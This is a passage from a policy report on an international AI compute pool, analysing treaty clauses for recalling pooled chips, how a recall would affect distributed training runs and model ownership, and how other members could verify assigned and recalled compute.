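|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | The recalling state | Minutes or hours | Britain's missiles under the Nassau agreement |
| Notice and reasons | The recalling state, which must explain itself | The notice period | Withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Review of the intended use | The body | Days or weeks | The strictest of the 1982 plutonium schemes |
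| Vote | The other members | Days or weeks, and the answer may be no | The American offer of 1960 to leave submarines with NATO |

### Immediate recall on the state's own judgement

The loosest clause would copy the Nassau exception, which let the British government decide for itself when supreme national interests were at stake. A government could recall its compute on the night of a cyberattack without disclosing what it knew about the attacker. It would also find such a treaty easier to join. If the machines were on its own territory, it could probably take them back anyway, so a stricter clause might only turn an honest recall into a breach.

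The drawback is that the other members could hardly ever show that the government was wrong. They would also have to plan for the sudden loss of any part of the pool.

The European Civil Protection Pool works on similar terms. States register firefighting aircraft, rescue teams and other emergency assets in advance, and lend them when a disaster overwhelms another country. Its legal basis is the European Union's *Decision No 1313/2013/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), still in force in its December 2023 version.

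Under Article 11, the assets remain available for national purposes at all times, and the state that registered them makes the final decision on whether to send them. It may hold them back because of a domestic emergency, force majeure (an event beyond its control) or, in exceptional cases, other "serious reasons", but must inform the European Commission as soon as possible. It may withdraw a team already working abroad for the same reasons, after consulting the Commission, which has no veto. These terms reflect the EU's limited powers in civil protection. The EU treaties let it support and coordinate this work but leave the responsibility with the states, as the Casimir Pulaski Foundation (2026), a Polish think tank, explains.

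Countries and international organisations have activated the wider EU mechanism more than 900 times since 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks 25 years of disaster response after 900 global calls* (2026). States can therefore cooperate often while keeping a right to hold assets back, though the figure doesn't show how often they have used that right.

The EU found that voluntary lending wasn't enough when several countries had large fires at once, so in 2019 it added a reserve called rescEU, with stricter terms. States host these assets but may use them nationally only when the EU doesn't need them. The Commission decides where they go, in close coordination with the host. A compute pool could make the same distinction, giving a state an immediate right to recall chips it had bought itself and a much weaker right over chips bought with common funds.

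These rules may change soon, though probably not by much. A Commission proposal of July 2025, available from the Council of the EU, would replace the decision from 2028 but leave the wording of the right to hold assets back almost unchanged. The European Parliament has adopted its negotiating position and is ready to start talks with the governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*.

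### How tribunals have treated security exceptions

If a treaty lets a tribunal hear disputes, even a self-judging clause may not leave the whole decision to the state. The state's discretion depends largely on whether the exception covers measures that *are* necessary for security or measures that the state *considers* necessary.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has decided two cases of the first kind. In 1986 it ruled on American measures against Nicaragua, including mining its harbours and cutting off trade. The treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, so the court judged necessity for itself and ruled against the United States. It took the same approach in 2003, when it found that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms didn't meet a similar test.

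The leading case of the second kind began in 2016, when Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Ukraine-Russia border by road or rail. The goods had to go through Belarus instead, with special seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods unless it gave special permission. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Russia relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies, so the WTO panel couldn't review the matter. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel couldn't review it.

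In its report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected that argument but still found for Russia. It divided the decision between itself and the state:

- The panel decides objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. It defined an emergency broadly, to include armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state.
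- The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and explain them. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
- The panel checks that the measures are a plausible way of protecting those interests.
- The state decides whether the measures are necessary.

The panel found support in the drafting history. In 1947 members of the American delegation disagreed about whether each state should interpret the exception for itself. One delegate said it would be better to abandon the planned trade charter than to give states "a legal escape from compliance". The delegates who feared abuse won the vote. Seventy years later, the American government defended a position close to the one its delegation had rejected.

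Russia had explained very little about the emergency, saying it couldn't disclose more, and had described it partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory", since the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. The panel also treated who was responsible for the emergency as irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis in which it had itself annexed Crimea.

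A case note of the same name in the *American Journal of International Law* describes the report as the WTO's first ruling on the exception. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, observe that the ruling did not let members alone decide whether the exception applies, and left later panels room to review abuse. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium responded to an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members left, so the rulings never took effect.

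An investment dispute over Indian satellites is a closer parallel to a recall of compute. In 2011 India cancelled a private company's lease of satellite capacity because it wanted the radio spectrum for its armed forces and other public services. Foreign shareholders sued under a treaty with an exception for essential security interests. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), most of the tribunal accepted the cancellation for the 60% of the spectrum reserved for the military, but held that India had expropriated the other 40%. A tribunal could divide a recall of chips in the same way, according to the jobs the chips were running.

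A state that recalled its chips during an armed conflict would therefore probably win before a tribunal like the WTO's, even if it gave little explanation. It might lose if it claimed that an economic setback was an emergency, or if it used the chips for something unrelated. But a recall clause needs a much faster tribunal than the WTO's, because Ukraine waited 31 months for its ruling, and world AI capacity would more than triple in that time at its recent growth rate.

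### Recall after notice and stated reasons

The best-known model for a recall clause is Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It governs withdrawal from the treaty, but a recall clause could use the same procedure. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state what those events are.

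The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets a state decide for itself whether to withdraw, and no one else has to accept its reasons, whether or not its allegations are true (Kirgis 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). Customary law arguably requires good faith, but the treaty provides no way to establish whether the state is acting in good faith.

North Korea used Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, after reaching an agreement with the United States. The three-month notice period had given diplomats time to negotiate.

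North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out on 27 December 2002, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 it made its second attempt to withdraw, announcing that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

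In its withdrawal statement, North Korea echoed the NPT by claiming that American hostility threatened the state's "supreme interests" (KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003)). Its ambassador told reporters the same day that the country had no intention of producing nuclear weapons (United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003)), but it tested one in October 2006.

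The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. Three months later, neither they nor the treaty's depositary governments had issued a formal statement on North Korea's argument about notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. Kirgis points out that Article X promises three months' notice but doesn't clearly make notice a condition of withdrawal. A state that gives no notice may still have left, and may owe only reparation to anyone it harmed. The Security Council could respond with sanctions, but any permanent member could veto them.

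A recall clause can avoid this problem by giving a recall no legal effect until the body receives notice of it. The notice period would have to be much shorter than three months. A day or two would give the body time to save its work and the other members time to offer help, but even that could be too long during a cyberattack.

Stated reasons are useful even when nobody can reject them. The other members can compare them with what the state later does, and a tribunal may enforce the duty to give them. In 2008, for example, the ICJ considered France's refusal to send Djibouti a judicial file. Their treaty let France refuse if it considered that sending the file would harm its essential interests, and the court gave France wide discretion. But the court held that France had broken the treaty by failing to explain its refusal properly.

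### Recall after a review or a vote

The body could instead review how the state plans to use its chips before releasing them, much as the IAEA would have assessed a "statement of use" under the strictest plutonium scheme. This would help most against a state that wanted to train a forbidden model under cover of a real emergency. Reviewers would only have to judge whether the planned computing jobs made sense, which is easier than judging how serious a threat is.

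But a review takes time, and it means sharing secrets with officials from other countries. To shorten it, each state could submit the programs it expected to run in an emergency, such as a model that searches hospital networks for intruders, and the body could approve them in peacetime. The state could then start those programs at once and seek a review only for anything new. The treaty could also let a recall go ahead if the body hadn't answered by a set deadline.

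Requiring a vote would restrain a member most, and a recall that passed would be hard to dispute. But the voters would have an interest in refusing. In the pool of five states with 100,000 chips each, the other four would be voting on whether to give up a fifth of the pool's computing power, perhaps while under threat from the same attackers. An unpopular government might lose however serious its emergency was, so a state that needed to win a vote wouldn't really have a right of recall.

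Votes make more sense for long or very large recalls, where a few days' delay matters less and the other members lose more.

### If the treaty has no recall clause

Most of the AI proposals have no terms for recall, and several have none for withdrawal either. A state that pooled its compute under one of those proposals would have to rely on general international law, which would help it only in rare cases.

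The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) governs treaties between states. Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Article 57 lets the parties suspend a treaty at any time if they all agree, so a state could ask for its chips back, but any other member could refuse.

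Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Cyberattacks would rarely qualify, because governments expect them. If the negotiators discussed a recall clause and left it out, a state could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the need.

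Article 61 applies when a treaty can't be performed because something indispensable to it has been destroyed. It might excuse a state from supplying chips that an enemy had bombed, but it wouldn't give the state any chips to use. If a state assigned its compute through an agreement with the international body itself, the nearest rules would be in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), which largely repeats the rules for treaties between states.

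A state that took its chips back when the treaty did not allow it could plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law. The state would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and that the breach was the only way to protect that interest. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states, and the state must not have contributed to the emergency. A treaty can rule the plea out.

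Hungary tried this argument after it stopped work in 1989 on dams it was building on the Danube with Czechoslovakia. It feared damage to the environment and water supplies. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that necessity can excuse a breach, but said that the state isn't the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. The court ruled against Hungary, partly because Hungary had other ways of dealing with the danger and had helped to create the situation. It also rejected Hungary's argument about changed circumstances.

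The hardest requirement to meet with compute would be that the state had no other way. If it could have rented chips, even at great expense, or if the body had offered to run its defensive jobs, the plea would probably fail. A state under armed attack would have a better argument, because international law also excuses lawful acts of self-defence. Otherwise, a government could learn only afterwards whether it had been entitled to act, so it has good reason to insist on a recall clause before it assigns any compute.

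### A specimen clause

The clause below combines parts of all four types. Its numbers are examples that negotiators would need to adjust to the size of the pool.

1. **Trigger.** A member may recall compute when an armed attack, a cyberattack or another sudden event gravely threatens its territory, its people or the services on which their lives depend. Economic difficulty, a disagreement with the body, another state's progress in AI and an emergency that the member itself caused are not grounds for recall.
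2. **Decision-maker.** The member's head of government decides, in good faith, whether a recall is necessary.
3. **Notice.** The recall takes effect when the body receives notice of it. Within 24 hours, the member states what has happened, how much compute it is taking and which jobs it will run. It may give secret details to the disputes panel alone.
4. **Amount.** The member may take 10% of its assigned compute at once. It may take the rest after 72 hours unless two-thirds of the other members object. A member under physical armed attack may take everything at once. If the member asks, the body provides the same capacity on machines elsewhere.
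5. **Permitted uses.** The member may run existing models and other software to deal with the emergency, including for military defence. The treaty's limits on training continue to apply.
6. **Duration.** A recall lasts 30 days. The member may renew it twice with a new statement. After 90 days it needs the consent of a majority of the other members, unless the armed attack continues.
7. **Return.** The member returns the same capacity, in H100 equivalents, within seven days of the end of the emergency or of the recall period, whichever comes first. It need not replace machines that the emergency destroyed.
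8. **Compensation.** The member makes up the lost machine time within a year. If it had no valid ground for the recall, it makes up twice the time and pays the other members' direct costs.
9. **Disputes.** Any member may ask a standing panel of three to decide whether the emergency is real and whether the jobs are a plausible response to it. The panel rules within 14 days. The recall continues in the meantime, but a member that loses must return the compute within 48 hours.

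The division of work between the head of government and the panel follows the WTO ruling. This clause also adds the rule from the law of necessity that a state can't rely on an emergency it caused, since the WTO panel ignored who had caused the emergency.

The vote in the fourth paragraph favours the recalling state, because the other members must organise to stop the recall. In the pool of five, three of the other four would have to object.

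Recalling 10% would give one of the five states 10,000 chips at once. If each copy of a large model needed 16 chips, the state could run 625 copies, each of which could serve many users. Whether 10,000 chips are too few to be dangerous depends on the treaty's training limit. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. That is a hundredth of the limit in Forethought's proposal but ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chips would reach the lower limit in about three days. Under that limit, the cap on how many chips a state may recall would do little to protect the other members, who would have to rely on the rule about permitted uses.

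The separate duty to return the compute comes from the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France. French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand in 1985, and France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific atoll for three years. It brought both home early, one for urgent medical treatment. In 1990 a tribunal accepted that the medical removal was justified, but held that France broke the agreement by not sending the agent back after the emergency had passed. Likewise, a state could lawfully recall its compute in an emergency and then breach the treaty by not returning it afterwards.

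### Testing the clause

**An armed attack.** Missiles hit one of the five states, which recalls all 100,000 chips for air defence and military planning. The clause works well here because the emergency is obvious, military use is allowed, and the state can keep the chips for as long as the attack continues. It would be harder to apply if each side claimed the other had attacked first. The panel would then have 14 days to decide a question that governments and historians might dispute for decades, and it might well avoid answering. Members could agree in advance to follow a finding by the UN General Assembly, which no state can veto, but the Assembly may not make one in time.

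**A cyberattack on the power grid.** In the first hours of a national blackout, nobody may know whether an attack or a fault caused it. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack, but investigators later traced the blackout to a failure of voltage control. The clause covers "another sudden event", so the government can start using 10,000 chips as soon as it has notified the body, without first identifying an attacker. It can give the panel sensitive details in secret.

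Those chips would need about 15 megawatts, which the state might prefer to keep for hospitals. It could ask for the same capacity in another member's data centre, provided its network connections still worked. A government that wanted all its chips at once might call the cyberattack an armed attack. NATO members have accepted since 2014 that a serious cyberattack could be one. The word "physical" in the fourth paragraph is there to prevent this, but it also means the state would have to wait 72 hours for the other 90,000 chips.

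**A state that wants to race ahead.** A government believes a rival is close to a much stronger model. It can't recall its compute for that reason, so it cites a real but minor cyberattack on a ministry. It gets 10,000 chips at once. The other members have three days to review its request for the remaining 90,000, which is out of proportion to the attack, and three of them can block it.

If they were fooled, the state could have close to 100,000 chips for about 90 days. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, roughly a third of Forethought's limit, so the state would need chips from elsewhere to cross it. Under Scher and colleagues' limit, the same chips could complete a forbidden run in about seven hours, long before the panel ruled. A treaty with a limit that low would need a stricter clause, perhaps one that released chips only for programs the body had already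 approved.

A government that held the machines and the keys could ignore the panel, but the other members would have a ruling within two weeks and could cut off that government's access to the pool's models and machines. Under a clause like the one agreed at Nassau, the same government could insist that it had done nothing wrong.

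## What happens to training runs and models when a member recalls its compute?

If each member's site trains its own complete copy of the model, the remaining sites can continue the run after a recall, but more slowly. In the example of five states, losing 100,000 of 500,000 chips on day 40 of a 100-day run would delay the finish by about 15 days. The delay could be much longer if the recalled site held the only saved copy of the model. Models are harder to deal with than machines because a state may keep a copy of a model it returns.

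### How the chips share the work

A frontier model is too big for one chip. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives figures for a model with 535 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training, because the chips store its latest correction and a record of past corrections as well as its value. The total is almost 8 TiB (1 TiB is 1,024 GiB). An Nvidia B200 chip has 185 GiB of memory, so it takes more than forty of them just to hold the model.

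To train faster, developers run several copies of the model at once. Each copy, called a replica, may occupy thousands of chips and works through its own share of the training data. After each batch, the replicas combine their corrections, apply the same change to their weights and start the next batch. If one replica is late, the others have to wait for it, or their weights would no longer match.

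With the ordinary method, one broken chip can therefore stop the whole run. Engineers then restart it from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, the record of past corrections and the position in the training data. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's system in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A batch takes about 20 seconds and the system saves a checkpoint every 100 batches, so a sudden stop loses at most about 33 minutes of work, plus the time it takes to restart.

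Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster at Meta's scale, with 100,000 chips, has a failure every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, so it does useful work only 44% of the time. They changed the software so that healthy replicas of the model keep training while the broken one restarts and copies the current weights from a healthy one. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes, which would raise useful time to 80%.

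The five states' pool would be five times as large, but one company can now build a cluster of that size. SpaceX's Colossus 2 combines 550,000 newer chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 500,000 chips would have a failure about every four minutes, and it would hardly advance if each failure led to a ten-minute restart. Any run of that size must therefore already be able to drop a replica and continue, which is most of what it needs to survive a recall.

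### How far apart can the sites be?

Companies already train models across neighbouring buildings. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, and its first stage has trained new models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Signals between Meta's buildings take about 30 times as long as signals within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues keep each replica of the model in one building and send only the corrections between buildings.

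The same layout could work across a continent with enough fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a very large run over 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network. It would take at most 5 days longer than a 100-day run on one site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. But each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. That might be affordable between neighbouring countries, but it would be much harder across an ocean. (The modelled run uses about 3.7 million chips, and a smaller one would need less capacity.)

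Other methods reduce the traffic instead. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own replica for many batches before sharing the overall change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also lets the sites run at their own pace. A central program, the synchroniser, combines the changes that have arrived without waiting for missing sites. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, at about the speed of a single site. The ordinary method was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same connections, although a serious project would have reserved better connections.

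In separate tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, their method gave about the same quality as ordinary training. Frontier models are much larger, but there is some reason to expect the method to work for them too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such systems, cites evidence that DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over slow connections, includes a theoretical analysis in which communication limits also ease as models grow.

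The nearest thing to a real recall is a small experiment on public supercomputers. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. A coordinator assigned each site small blocks of training data and reclaimed them if the site dropped out. Sites left four times during the 24-hour run. When Frontier's first job crashed, for example, it was holding nine blocks, and the coordinator gave five to LUMI and four to Frontier's restarted job. Later LUMI and Frontier both dropped out and Snellius continued alone. The run neither lost nor repeated any data.

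However, the three-site model predicted text less well than a model trained on one site, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 (lower is better). Training across two sites took almost 20 hours, compared with less than 6 on Snellius alone. Part of the delay came from mismatched machines. In one test, the faster site was idle for 75% of each round, and giving it more work cut that to 8%. The model was also tiny, at 0.6 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a run can continue after sites leave, but it is weak evidence of how much speed a frontier run would lose.

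### A recall on day 40

Suppose the five states' run would take 100 days on all 500,000 chips, and one state recalls its 100,000 chips after day 40. The remaining work would have taken 60 days on the full pool. On four-fifths of the chips it takes 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 days, so the run ends on day 115.

If a recall removes a fifth of the pool's computing power during a 100-day training run, it delays the run by a quarter of the time remaining. A recall on day 10 would add 22.5 days, and one on day 90 would add 2.5. Restarting adds little to this if each site holds complete replicas of the model. Even if the state gave no warning and the whole run had to restart from its last checkpoint, the pool would lose less than an hour at Meta's checkpoint and restart times. It might lose days if engineers had to redivide the model among the remaining chips.

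The pool would also process less data in each batch unless each remaining replica processed more. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect of missing replicas on 256 chips and found no significant harm to the final model. The calculation therefore assumes that this result holds at a much larger scale and that the remaining chips lose no efficiency.

Three things could make the damage much worse.

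**The only checkpoint is at the recalled site.** In Meta's system just one replica saves the weights, since all the replicas are identical. If that replica's storage is in the recalling state, the others can save a new checkpoint from their own memory, but only while they are still running. If the run stops first, training has to start over. With 400,000 chips that takes 125 days, so the run ends on day 165. With a copy from day 30 stored in another country, it would end on about day 128.

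Recalling a site that serves as the network's hub can disrupt training at the other sites. In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, a synchroniser holds the shared version of the model. If the synchroniser were in the recalling state, the other sites could keep training separately for a while but couldn't combine their work until they set up a new one. A ring of cables has a similar weakness, since removing one site breaks the ring unless there is a second route.

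**The site holds part of the model that no other site has.** Some systems, including the one in *Agora*, divide a model into stages and assign each stage to different machines. If all the machines for one stage were in one country, that country's recall would immediately stop the whole run.

The pool can avoid all three if it saves checkpoints in at least two countries, keeps a spare synchroniser, and gives each site complete replicas. These precautions cost little compared with 500,000 chips.

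### Partial recall, staged release and reserve capacity

The pool could also limit how many chips leave at once, or keep some out of the run for emergencies. The table uses the same 100-day run, with any recall on day 40. The 10,000-chip recalls match the share a state could take immediately under the specimen clause.

| Arrangement | Run ends on |
|---|---|
| No recall and no reserve | Day 100 |
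| One state takes 10,000 chips and keeps them | Day 101 |
| One state takes 100,000 chips and returns them after 30 days | Day 106 |
| One state takes 10,000 chips at once and 90,000 three days later, and keeps them | Day 114 |
| One state takes 100,000 chips at once and keeps them | Day 115 |
| Each state holds 10,000 chips in reserve from the start | Day 111, even if one state takes its reserve |
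| The pool holds 100,000 chips in reserve from the start | Day 125, even if one state takes that many |

A partial recall does so little damage that the other members have hardly any reason to resist it. Staged release is useful mainly because it gives the body three days to move data and checkpoints; it saves less than a day compared with releasing everything at once.

An idle reserve is hard to justify. Keeping 100,000 chips out of the run delays it by 25 days whether or not anyone recalls them, while losing them to a permanent recall on day 40 delays it by only 15. A small reserve in every country would give each state its first chips within minutes, but it would still delay every run by 11 days. A reserve makes more sense if the chips do other work that the body can stop at any moment, such as answering users' questions or running small experiments.

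Engineers also build redundancy into the run. *SPARe* (2026) describes a method that combines redundancy with checkpoints. In simulations of a cluster of 600,000 H100s, it improved training time by 40–50% over the alternatives, including checkpoints alone. These results strongly support using redundancy against scattered failures, but a recall removes a fifth of the chips at once, so redundancy would help only if the duplicated work were in different countries.

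### Handing over a site

An orderly handover would have five steps.

1. **Notice.** The state tells the body which machines it wants and when. The body stops sending them new jobs and tells the other sites to expect one fewer replica.
2. **Checkpoint.** The operators let the current batch finish, which takes seconds, and make sure that at least two sites in other countries have a complete checkpoint. If they need to send one, the 8 TiB in Wojdyla's example would take just under two hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Another site should load the checkpoint successfully before anyone deletes the original.
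3. **Removal of data and weights.** The site may hold other members' training data, users' records and the weights of joint models. Overwriting all of this could take days. It is much quicker to keep the files encrypted from the start and destroy the key, which makes them unreadable. The operators then restart the machines to clear their memory.
4. **Change of keys.** The state closes the body's accounts at the site and issues new ones to its own staff. The body replaces every password and key that the site's staff could have used elsewhere in the pool. Otherwise each side could still interfere with the other.
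5. **Return of control.** The state runs a short test job, then starts its emergency work. Both sides record the time and the number of chips, since the state may later owe the pool that much computing.

A state under cyberattack might not be able to wait for the second and third steps. If the body already keeps recent checkpoints abroad and encrypts everything at the site, the state can stop the pool's jobs, restart the machines and begin its own work. The pool's encrypted files can stay on the disks until there is time to delete them. The other members would still have to trust that nobody had copied the weights or the encryption key beforehand, which is a problem for inspectors to address.

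Members would need to practise for a recall. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025; first posted in October 2023) proposed regular drills for MAGIC, the single international AI facility that Miotti had helped design. Regulators would act as if the risk from AI had passed an acceptable limit, and time how long they took to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would also test whether they could reach AI developers and compute providers quickly.

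Miotti wanted to know how fast everyone could stop training, but a recall drill would also have to measure how long the other sites take to return to normal training. Taking one state's 100,000 chips out of the run for two hours would delay it by only 24 minutes, so members could hold a full drill several times a year.

### Who gets the model?

Recalling chips reduces the pool's computing power, but a state can take a copy of a model without reducing that power or depriving the pool of the model. The other members can't reliably get the copy back, though. A treaty can require a state to return chips within seven days of an emergency, and anyone can count them, but it is much harder to check whether a state has kept a promise to delete a model.

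Each member could hold a full copy of the model. This is the only arrangement that works when a state's connections abroad are down, and it lets a state start the model on its recalled chips at once. But it also gives thieves five places to steal the model from instead of one, and each member can modify its copy or use it in ways the others oppose.

At the other extreme, the body could keep the only copy of a model and let members use it over the network. The body could then limit how members used the model and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. But a state that had recalled its chips would still depend on the body's machines and the country hosting them, much as foreign users of Fable 5 depended on Anthropic and the US government.

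### Splitting the key

A compromise is to encrypt the weights, give every member the encrypted file, and split the key so that a set number of members must combine their parts to open it. Forethought's two-thirds rule for founders would work roughly this way. The standard method is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose that the key is the number 42, and that any three of the five states should be able to recover it. The body picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 2, and forms the curve *y* = 42 + 5*x* + 2*x*². It gives each state one point on the curve:

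| State (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its part (*y*) | 49 | 60 | 75 | 94 | 117 |

The body then destroys the formula. The key is the curve's value at *x* = 0, which no state has. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three states can work out the key together. The first three would calculate 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Two states can't, because a curve of this type can pass through their two points and have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap round at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so that two states learn nothing about the key.

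With a threshold of three, a state that recalled its chips would need two others to help before it could run the model. That is easier than winning a vote among all the members, but the state would still need others' consent, and it might need it in the middle of an attack. The two could hand over their parts in advance, but the state would then in effect have a full copy. A higher threshold protects better against misuse but makes it easier for a few members to block everyone. If the threshold were four, any two states could keep the model locked.

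Splitting the decryption key protects a model only while it is in storage. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy the weights. Some chips can encrypt their memory so that even their owner can't read it, but a government that has the machines could spend months trying to defeat that protection.

A pool whose members can recall their compute can't fully protect both a training run and the model's weights. A run survives a recall best if every site has a complete replica of the model, but then every state has a full set of working weights in its own building. Dividing the model between countries would keep any one state from holding all the weights, but one recall could stop the run. If the members mostly want to share costs, they should probably protect the run. If the pool is meant to stop any state from getting ahead, they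 might prefer to protect the weights and accept that a recall would be expensive.

Each member could keep a full copy of a model for defending networks, updated every few months, while the strongest model stays with the body or under a split key. A state that recalled its chips in an emergency could then run the defensive model on them without asking anyone. The other members would have to accept that a model good at finding security flaws can also help an attacker.

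### Who owns a half-trained model?

By day 40, the recalling state has supplied a fifth of the work. If it never returns its chips, it will have supplied only 8% of the finished run, and the other four states 23% each. It could reasonably claim a fifth of the unfinished model or a smaller share of the finished one, but a model's weights can't be split into shares.

A copy of the unfinished model might be valuable to the state, which could finish training it on its own 100,000 chips in 300 days. Training the same model from the beginning would take 500 days. The other members would have given the state a 200-day head start, possibly towards a model that the treaty forbids it to train alone.

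General law may not settle the matter, because in many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, and want any partnership agreement to protect what members bring and provide for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets. Those secrets would be a problem in a recall, because engineers who went home with the chips would still know how the joint model worked.

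Under the simplest rule, a recall would give a state no right to the unfinished model, and the state would have to delete its replica during the handover. It would remain a member and keep its claim to the finished model, though the treaty could reduce that claim if the state didn't make up the lost computing time. If the whole pool abandoned the run because of the recall, the members would need another rule, such as leaving the last checkpoint under a split key until they agreed to resume training or destroy it.

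## How can the other members check assigned and recalled compute?

The other members need to check whether a state has assigned all the compute it promised, whether the assigned machines do only approved work, and whether a state that recalls machines uses them only for the emergency it declared. Inspectors could start checking assigned machines now, though their checks would have gaps. Recalled machines are much harder to check, because a government under attack will want to keep outsiders away from them, and that is when the other members will most want to inspect them.

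Most of the technical tools exist only as designs or small trials. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown wouldn't work for a pool with a right of recall, because a state recalls its chips in order to run them.

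### Has the state assigned everything it promised?

To check assigned and recalled compute, the other members need a list of the state's chips. It is easiest to start the list at the factory, because few firms can make frontier AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore think that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

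The other members could check assigned and recalled compute with a registry that gives each chip an identity number and records every transfer. Belfield would add random audits of the chain of custody. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and classes registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no basic research. Some governments are starting to collect relevant data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

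A new registry would miss the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A pool of five states that buy their chips openly would probably have fewer unaccounted for, since the sellers' records would cover most purchases.

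Registration also has political opponents, who called it Orwellian when it appeared in Plan A, a 2026 proposal for an American-Chinese agreement on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, registered pharmacies and inspections. This is a good answer to worries about private citizens, but it is less helpful to a defence ministry, which has more secrets to protect from inspectors.

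The other members can use satellites to look for undeclared sites. This works well for sites above about 10 megawatts, because they need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

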